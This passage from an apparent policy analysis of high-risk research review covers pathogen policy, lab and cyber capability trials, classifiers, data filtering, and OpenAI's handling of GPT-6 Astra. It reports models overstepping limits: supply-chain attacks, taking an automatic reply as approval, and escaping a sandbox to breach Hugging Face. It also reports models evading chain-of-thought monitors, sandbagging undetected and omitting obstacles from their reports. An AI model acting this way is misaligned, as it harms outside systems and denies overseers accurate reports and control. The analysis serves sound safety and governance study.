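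The boundary between the forbidden and reviewable groups is less firm. It depends on whether the risk of a bad outcome is "substantial" or only potential, and a footnote says that medical benefits should be weighed against the harm to society. In Kaplow's terms the ban is a standard, although people usually expect a ban to be a rule. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, says the policy replaces several complex and subjective ones with a single clear standard. But Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source publication that the policy could turn out to be too lenient or too strict. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous.

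Other critics object to the ban itself. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. Their warning is an example of Sunstein's objection to strong precaution, because refusing the experiment also has dangers.

The policy mostly does not cover computer work. A team may use software to design a more dangerous virus unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The ban and the review apply once the team proposes to make the virus. This rule is easy to apply, but the ban and review come late if the design is the hard part and other people can obtain it.

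The 2025 suspensions remain in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up that body, so a project suspended in May 2025 would have waited about 17 months even if the agencies met the deadline. The 2014 pause lasted longer. In both cases the government stopped the research before working out how to review it, so scientists with fairly safe projects had to wait too.

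### Refusals after a first pass

If momentum is strong, reviewers can be expected to rarely refuse a project that has passed its first screen. The only usable figure comes from Stanford, where the panel asked the researchers on 16 proposals to respond to its concerns and refused none of those proposals. The sample is so small that a panel that refused one in six such proposals in the long run would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of refusing none. The published figures from the Commission and Microsoft don't show how many projects failed after a conditional pass.

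Momentum may not explain Stanford's result, since the institute had not released the money and most of the work had not been done. The projects may not have been very dangerous, or the panel's advice may have dealt with the problems. The panelists may also have felt social pressure, because they were reviewing their colleagues. Bernstein and colleagues kept the first round of comments anonymous and had the chairs handle later discussions, partly to protect those relationships.

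Coaching can be a good substitute for refusal when the possible harm is moderate. The earlier worked example assumed that a project either was controllable or wasn't, but a panel like Stanford's tries to make it controllable. Suppose the panel fixes some share of the uncontrollable projects in that example, then approves every project. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 200, it would have to fix about 89% of the uncontrollable ones before its review was better than immediate refusal. If the loss were only 10, the review would be better than refusal even if the panel fixed none. A panel that never refuses may therefore be suitable for reviewing a biased teaching tool but not a system that writes attacks.

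The pathogen record includes many late stops, because the 40 projects suspended in 2025 already had federal funding. But a new president ordered the suspensions, not the officials who had approved the projects. That fits Staw's finding that people are more committed to their own decisions than to decisions they inherit, though a change of government has many other effects. The order also suggests that a late refusal imposed from outside may be crude, since it applied to a whole category and stopped the tuberculosis projects with the rest.

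### Projects missing from the records

Each body's figures leave out some of the projects that matter most:

| Review body | Projects in the figures | Projects left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Proposals the institute already wanted to fund | Ideas that researchers never submitted |
| European Commission | Projects with signed grants | Proposals that failed or were withdrawn before signature |
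| Microsoft | Uses that employees submitted | Uses that employees dropped early or didn't recognise as sensitive |
| US government | Federally funded projects suspended in 2025 | Privately funded work, and experiments that scientists decided not to propose |

Withdrawals make refusal counts an especially poor measure of how strict a review body is. A researcher who hears informally that a proposal will fail may withdraw it to avoid an embarrassing refusal, or rewrite it and have it recorded as a success. The new American policy makes early withdrawals more likely because scientists must examine their own proposals before any agency sees them. It may be good if they abandon dangerous ideas at that point, but a very strict body could then have as few refusals on record as a very lenient one. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to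 have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. If it has that effect, the review body may receive few proposals that it would refuse.

Other projects are missing from the records because someone wrongly judged them harmless. The American policy partly remedies this by allowing its review body to audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not dangerous, and by requiring it to publish a yearly report on its recommendations. If it audited 1,000 declarations chosen at random and found serious mistakes in 10, outsiders could estimate that about 1% of the rest also had serious mistakes. Neither the audits nor the report will reveal much about privately funded research. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that, according to the policy itself, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work would require new legislation.

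Most of the figures also come from the organisations that run the reviews. The Stanford evaluation tried to limit bias by having researchers from outside the panel and the funding programme conduct the interviews, and by excluding an author who supervised some of the participants from the data analysis. Bernstein and colleagues report that a few researchers applied to the programme because it included an ethics review. Such people may be easier to work with than a company that sees the review as an obstacle to a launch.

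It is hardest to learn what the refused projects would have done. One of the suspended antibody studies might have led to a treatment, and one of the suspended pathogen experiments might have caused an outbreak, but the records would show neither. Reviewers can follow the projects they approve. Stanford's panel planned to examine its projects each year through the researchers' grant reports, which should show whether the researchers kept their promises, but not whether those promises prevented any harm. For refused projects, the closest substitute would be to follow the ones that found money elsewhere, though their results would be a biased guide because a second funder would probably pick the most promising or the least alarming.

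## Experiments on measuring danger and testing safeguards

A conditional pass is useful only if reviewers can measure how dangerous a project is and the applicant can show that its controls work. Records of past reviews contain little evidence on either point, but researchers have run experiments on both.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Some people fear that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, do very well on written biology tests, but a good written answer may not help someone who has never handled living cells. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether the models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks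 in a well-equipped laboratory. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

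So few people finished that this comparison is very uncertain. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

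The measures of partial progress are more informative, and they suggest that models helped modestly, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

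The trial may understate today's danger because the models dated from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available only partway through, and developers have released several more capable generations since. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer such errors. Users today may also be more skilled than the participants, who had four hours of training in using language models. Of the participants with access to the models, 40% never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

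In some ways, the work was easier in the trial than it would be for a real attacker. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into one continuous project. The models also ran without safety classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured something close to inherent risk, and a novice using an ordinary commercial service would probably have got less help.

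A committee could not order a trial like this for each proposal. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, so the models they tested were at least six months old by publication.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

A language model can carry out a cyberattack by itself but can't do physical lab work, so cyber tests can come closer than biology tests to the harm they are meant to predict. However, cyber tests can also cause that harm. OpenAI describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a practice network to attack and live access to the internet. The model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in. This is harm during the review itself, as described in the earlier decision analysis.

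AISI tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) told a pre-release version to break into a specified practice target. In most cases the model began with notes showing that every earlier attempt had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models made up the responses to its commands, so it could not reach any real system. The researchers counted how often it attacked outsiders, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software that the target used. This is called a supply-chain attack, because the victim installs the code along with software it trusts.

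Researchers ran 90 scenarios five times each. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs used up their budget before the model reached that stage, so longer runs might have produced higher figures. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how often Astra would attack outsiders during ordinary work.

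AISI obtained the 29.2% with the classifiers that are meant to block cyberattacks switched off, and Souly and colleagues think it likely that these would have stopped much of the behaviour. The figure therefore measures inherent risk, not the danger of the product that OpenAI sells. A committee can use it to judge how much risk the safeguards have to remove, but the residual risk depends on how well they do so, which OpenAI examined in its own tests.

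Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and Souly and colleagues believe this may account for some of what Astra did.

The experiment also provides some evidence about two simple controls. To test one, the researchers took ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing and added a sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. A clear instruction is easy to add and evidently worth giving, but an 8% failure rate is too high for a committee to accept in an agent that writes attacks on real software.

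Another control suggested for the flaw-finding agent was a rule that a person must approve each target. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. These results suggest that the company should not let the agent decide whether it has approval. The network could block every target until a named employee unlocks it.

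### How quickly the measurements age

In December 2026, AISI reported a harder test using Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

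Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. A committee that had judged the next model's abilities by GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been badly wrong. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

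This test also had limits. AISI again disabled the safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attacks, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, since more money, better tools or a human helper might improve their performance.

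A conditional pass should apply only to the model used in the tests. If the company later switches the flaw-finding agent to a stronger model, the pass should lapse until someone repeats the tests.

### Filtering the training data

Most safeguards take effect after training. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A committee can require this before a project starts, and it still offers some protection if someone steals the model, because the stolen copy also lacks the knowledge.

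In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material about biological threats out of a model's training data. They searched every document for terms connected with such threats and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. One version of the filter removed all the other documents. In another version, a small classifier read some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

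They then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested the models' knowledge. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder form of the test and did no worse on unrelated subjects. They still lacked knowledge of the subject that the filter had removed after up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

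Measuring a model's ignorance was difficult. O'Brien and colleagues used a public test with four answers to each question, where guessing should score 25%, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. A model could therefore appear dangerous because it was good at multiple-choice tests. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested models without showing them the options side by side. A committee that accepts a test score as evidence should ask whether anyone has checked the test for such shortcuts.

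The researchers also mixed deliberately false biology into the training data, expecting it to make the models even less useful to an attacker. It gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. A committee might have accepted this safeguard if an applicant had described it in a proposal without testing it.

The main results come from models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far smaller than the leading commercial models. The test covers factual knowledge related to biological threats, so it doesn't show directly whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Filtering also affects only what a model learns in training. The model can still use information it receives later, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one of several layers of protection.

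Later work has made the filter more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents, and that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The paper raises the possibility that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. It calls for experiments above 7 billion parameters.

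Filtering is of limited use for the flaw-finding agent, because a company can't remove knowledge of software attacks from a model whose job is to write them. Defensive and offensive computer skills overlap so much that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether filtering can separate them as an open question. The agent doesn't need virology, though, so the committee could require a model trained without it. If the company adapts someone else's model, it may struggle to prove it has met this condition, because developers' published descriptions of their models often omit how much data they filtered.

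### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A company that offers a model as a service can also run classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. Critics worry that such controls block too many legitimate requests and cost too much to run. The table gives figures on both points for two versions of Anthropic's classifiers, taken from the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

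| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Result of attack tests | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

The second version uses less compute because it screens all traffic with a very light check of the model's internal activity as it produces an answer. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that needs more compute. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a service that received a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block about 500 of them.

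Anthropic measured the 0.05% during a month of real use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but estimated the 1% for traffic to a different model, Claude Opus 4.0. The results of the attack tests aren't comparable with each other either, because the 4.4% comes from a fixed set of artificial attacks and the later figure from people who spent more than 1,700 hours searching for weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the second version, claims a fortyfold saving in computing over a heavier experimental design, not over the first version. Everyone who wrote it works at Anthropic.

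These appear to be the latest published figures of their kind. *Exstill*, a November 2026 paper on computer chips, still cites them when describing how leading developers screen their traffic. It adds that OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, at a "significant compute cost". Controls on an agent may therefore require more compute than controls on a chatbot.

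For weapons questions put to a chatbot, then, the burden of using classifiers is now a weak reason to refuse a project. Classifiers are less suited to the flaw-finding agent. Its authorised output is a working attack, which a cyber classifier would normally block, so the classifier would have to judge whether the target was permitted instead of whether the content was dangerous. Classifiers also protect only the service that runs them, so someone who stole a copy of the model could run it without them.

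### The rule of three

Suppose a company tests its agent 100 times and the agent never leaves its isolated network. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"), or 3% for 100 trials. If this agent ran 1,000 jobs a year, it could therefore still break out about 30 times a year.

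The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − q)ⁿ if the failure rate is q. The upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a perfect record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

Showing that a model is dangerous takes much less evidence than showing that a safeguard works. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it would succeed there more than three quarters of the time. Twelve tests of a safeguard without a break-in would show, with the same confidence, only that it fails less than about a quarter of the time.

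Under the same rule, reviewers would have to catch about 545 uncontrollable projects in a row to show that their miss rate is at most 0.55%, the break-even rate in the worked example with a loss of 2,000. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 860 projects.

No review body is likely to see that many. Microsoft's reviewers received about 450 sensitive cases in their latest reported year. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred was uncontrollable. Collecting 545 uncontrollable projects would then take about 120 years. The reviewers would also need to know which projects were uncontrollable. They can't learn this about the projects they refuse, and they may learn it about the ones they approve only when something terrible happens.

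A committee could test reviewers by planting proposals with hidden flaws among the real ones. Planting 55 of them, enough for a limit of 5.5%, would be laborious but possible. This would measure how often reviewers miss flaws that the test's designers thought of, but reviewers might miss new flaws at a quite different rate.

If the trials were independent, one failure in Anthropic's 198,000 attempts would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 4.7/n, or roughly 1 in 42,000. But when the same person tries variations on one idea, those attempts are not independent. Someone who finds a weakness can also use it repeatedly and tell others, so the number of skilled people who searched, and how long they searched, may matter more than the number of attempts.

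### Catastrophic cases

Other industries also have to assess the risk of disasters that happen too rarely to count. Jackson and colleagues describe how the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into smaller events that engineers could observe, such as a component failing. The study estimated the probability of each event and combined the estimates.

This approach can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose a stolen attack can cause a catastrophe only if two separate barriers both fail. With 41 clean trials of each barrier, the upper bound for each is about 7.3%, and their product is about 0.54%, below the 0.55% limit. Multiplying the bounds is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If the second fails half the time when the first does, the combined figure is about 3.7%, nearly seven times the limit. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method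 needs failure modes that can be specified in advance. Engineers can do this fairly well for a reactor, but not for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended surroundings.

A company can also reduce the loss from the worst outcome. In the worked example, reducing it from 2,000 to 200 raises the tolerable miss rate tenfold, so reviewers would have to catch about 55 uncontrollable projects in a row instead of 545. Limiting how many attacks the agent can hold at once might achieve some of this reduction, and inspectors could check the limit directly without waiting for a rare failure.

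Some projects will allow neither approach, because a single failure would be catastrophic and testers can't divide the route to it into parts they can examine. Even careful testing that finds no failures can't justify approving such a project. A full review would only delay the refusal unless the applicant can offer other evidence, such as proof that the system lacks a capability it would need to cause the harm.

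## Cases in which developers reached their own stop lines

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do with GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model that could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write working attacks on them. Astra had many other abilities, but this one made it the closest real counterpart to the flaw-finding agent. OpenAI had said since 2023 that it would not keep developing a model at the "critical" level of danger without adequate safeguards.

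### How OpenAI worded the rule

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated a model's danger as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. Staff would rate each model without and then with its safeguards, and the two ratings correspond closely to inherent and residual risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its residual rating was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. A model with a critical inherent rating could therefore be developed further if safeguards brought its residual rating down to high. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. Work that made the model safer could continue in any case.

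The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

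| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber ability | Finds unknown flaws and writes working attacks across all software projects, without human help | Does the same in many hardened, real-world critical systems |
| Condition for further development | Residual rating of high or lower | OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| How staff judge the safeguards | Repeat the danger tests on the model with its safeguards | Assess how well each safeguard works |
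| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and suitable testers are available |

Under both versions, a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Both versions take safeguards into account, so neither is a categorical refusal, which would have committed OpenAI never to build a model with these abilities. Conditional halts are common in the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the testing organisation METR, describes promises to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready.

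The 2025 definition of Critical cyber ability is easier to meet, so in that respect OpenAI made its rule stricter. But it also made the conditions for ending a halt less definite. Under the 2023 rule, a model had to score below critical when staff retested it with its safeguards. OpenAI later called this method flawed, which is a reasonable criticism because a model that refuses ordinary test questions may still answer a skilled attacker. The replacement depends on words such as "sufficiently", which OpenAI does not quantify. Read literally, one part of the new rule requires only that OpenAI write down a standard.

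As of April 2025, OpenAI had given examples of adequate safeguards only for High models, and it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about a dangerous model, but the chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

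### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, before OpenAI had announced anything about Astra, containment failed during a test of other models. Agents attempting ExploitGym, a set of attack-writing tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes, which it describes as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions and restrict what it can do.

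OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards then on its commercial products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, OpenAI protected the public better from its customers' agents than from its own experiments. It had focused its monitoring on employees' use of advanced models and on its largest training runs, leaving out some tests and training that used tools.

Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

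This is a real case of the harm during review that the earlier decision analysis called h. A committee that grants conditional passes would have to put controls on the tests as well as the product. The controls on the tests might need to be stricter, because testers deliberately push a model to attack things.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls |
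| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with restrictions on advanced cyber work |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the stricter controls, including isolated test environments, network access limits, model encryption and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Astra work that already met these requirements could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

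The pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, for the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the Preparedness Framework, which had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold, but the dates make this link doubtful. OpenAI wrote on 18 August as if the two weeks were already over. If so, the pause began by 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later said that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its systems. The partial stop on 7 August, and perhaps the longer hold on the largest run, are therefore clearer applications of the Critical rule.

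OpenAI restarted that run, which was for future versions of Astra, once it had new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

The evidence for the Critical rating came from tests in which Astra produced dangerous attacks. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

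OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers issued repairs, OpenAI had working attacks on software that billions of people use. A pilot of the flaw-finding agent would cause the same problem.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This resembles the limited access that Whittlestone and Clarke suggested for powerful capabilities where a ban isn't feasible.

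### The safeguards and their test results

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers to catch what the training missed, and searched past conversations for signs of abuse. On its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through.

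But an attacker can keep trying. If 20 different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. This calculation shows that refusals alone could not have been enough. It doesn't estimate how often attackers succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and the classifiers might still block an answer that the model was willing to give.

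To test for a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets, called honeypots, in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of tests, but Astra never did. Astra sometimes attacked outsiders in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, so its result in OpenAI's tests may not hold in other settings.

Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported that models that often reasoned about how they might be evaluated unexpectedly obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, so the honeypot comparison between Astra and Sol is probably some guide to which behaves better there, even if neither percentage would be the same.

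Monitoring was meant to catch what the other safeguards missed. In the system OpenAI described on 18 August, detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and send anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the job if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first detection. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches, while Anthropic estimated about 1% for its chatbot classifiers.

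Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. Part of the monitoring system reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controlled this reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, the monitors failed to detect it, and Astra could also evade them in some sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that Astra mostly did this when instructed to, and that it received about half as many serious misbehaviour flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a model that hides its reasoning well may also receive fewer flags.

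### What outsiders could check

Anyone with access to Astra could try to make it write an attack, and software maintainers could confirm that the flaws OpenAI reported were real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception.

Outsiders could not check most of the facts relevant to the Critical rule. They had to take OpenAI's word that it paused the training, that the jobs it resumed met the new requirements, and that it had those requirements in place before 28 August. The 91.5% figure comes from the company's own set of jailbreaks, so another laboratory could run a similar test but not necessarily the same one.

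### Did OpenAI specify a Critical standard?

Compliance with the 2025 rule depends on whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard before it resumed work. There is some evidence that it had. By 18 August the company had stricter requirements for Astra than for most other models, including isolation from the internet and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It says it resumed the large run only after putting new requirements in place. The rule did not require OpenAI to publish the standard, so an internal document would be enough.

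However, OpenAI had not made the framework update it had expected to make first. On 18 August it was still promising to revise the document, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes the rewrite as under way. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered "initial guidelines" and said a framework was still in progress. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI said it aspired to safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

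A passage in *Path to Astra* comes closest to a published Critical standard. It requires safeguards that robustly prevent malicious users from developing the most serious kind of attacks, and that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI published the passage four days after restarting the large run and didn't say what failure rate would count as robust.

OpenAI probably had written requirements before it restarted the run, which may technically satisfy the rule. But it had not published a Critical standard with a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company set its standard independently of Astra or at a level Astra could meet.

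The work that continued after 7 August is harder to reconcile with the promise to halt. If the controls announced that day were the Critical standard, OpenAI had that standard ready within a day of learning that it might need one. If they were not, the rule seems to require stopping all further development of Astra, but the company stopped only part of it. OpenAI could answer that the halt applies once a model is Critical, and that on 7 August it merely couldn't rule out that Astra was. This is a fair reading, but it rewards a company for being slow to reach a firm conclusion. A committee could avoid the problem by treating "cannot rule out" as "yes" until the tests are complete.

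### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped a planned October release of its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

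This is the clearest example in these cases of a controls requirement ending in refusal. OpenAI had already built the model and planned its launch, so it had the motives that usually lead a company to go ahead. It still refused to release that version. The refusal covered only the release of that one version, and someone could still have stolen the trained model.

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the shelving became public; the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. The new model was more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it used recent flaws in Chrome and V8 to run an attacker's code on a computer in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened its default restrictions and accepted that the new model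 would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If the tests measured the same fault, this suggests that OpenAI fixed much of what was wrong with GPT-6.1. But the new models more often left out obstacles when reporting on their work, and they were initially easier to jailbreak. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals in response to the jailbreak results. It released both models while still investigating why they left out obstacles. So not every bad result stops a release, and OpenAI hasn't published a rule that would predict which ones do.

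### Anthropic's revised pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company withdrew this promise when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

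The argument for the new condition is the familiar one that a less careful rival will build the same thing. If several companies are level, a pause by one may do little except give another the lead. But companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety when they are level, so the condition removes the pledge when outsiders would most want it. If two rivals both adopted the condition and neither had a significant lead, neither would be bound to pause.

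OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for rivals in a narrower way. The company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if:

- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- OpenAI publicly admits the change
- its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's

OpenAI didn't invoke this clause in its announcements about Astra. The August pauses also show that a leading developer can withstand stopping some work for a few weeks in a competitive market, but they are little evidence of whether it could withstand stopping for a year.

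Anthropic announced its change openly, so governments and customers at least know not to rely on the old promise. A company that keeps a strict promise on paper but reinterprets it under pressure may mislead them more.

### Reviews between stages

By November 2026 OpenAI was describing a more regular procedure. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next:

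- research, in which staff train and test the model in sandboxes
- internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work
- external deployment, in which the public or other organisations use it

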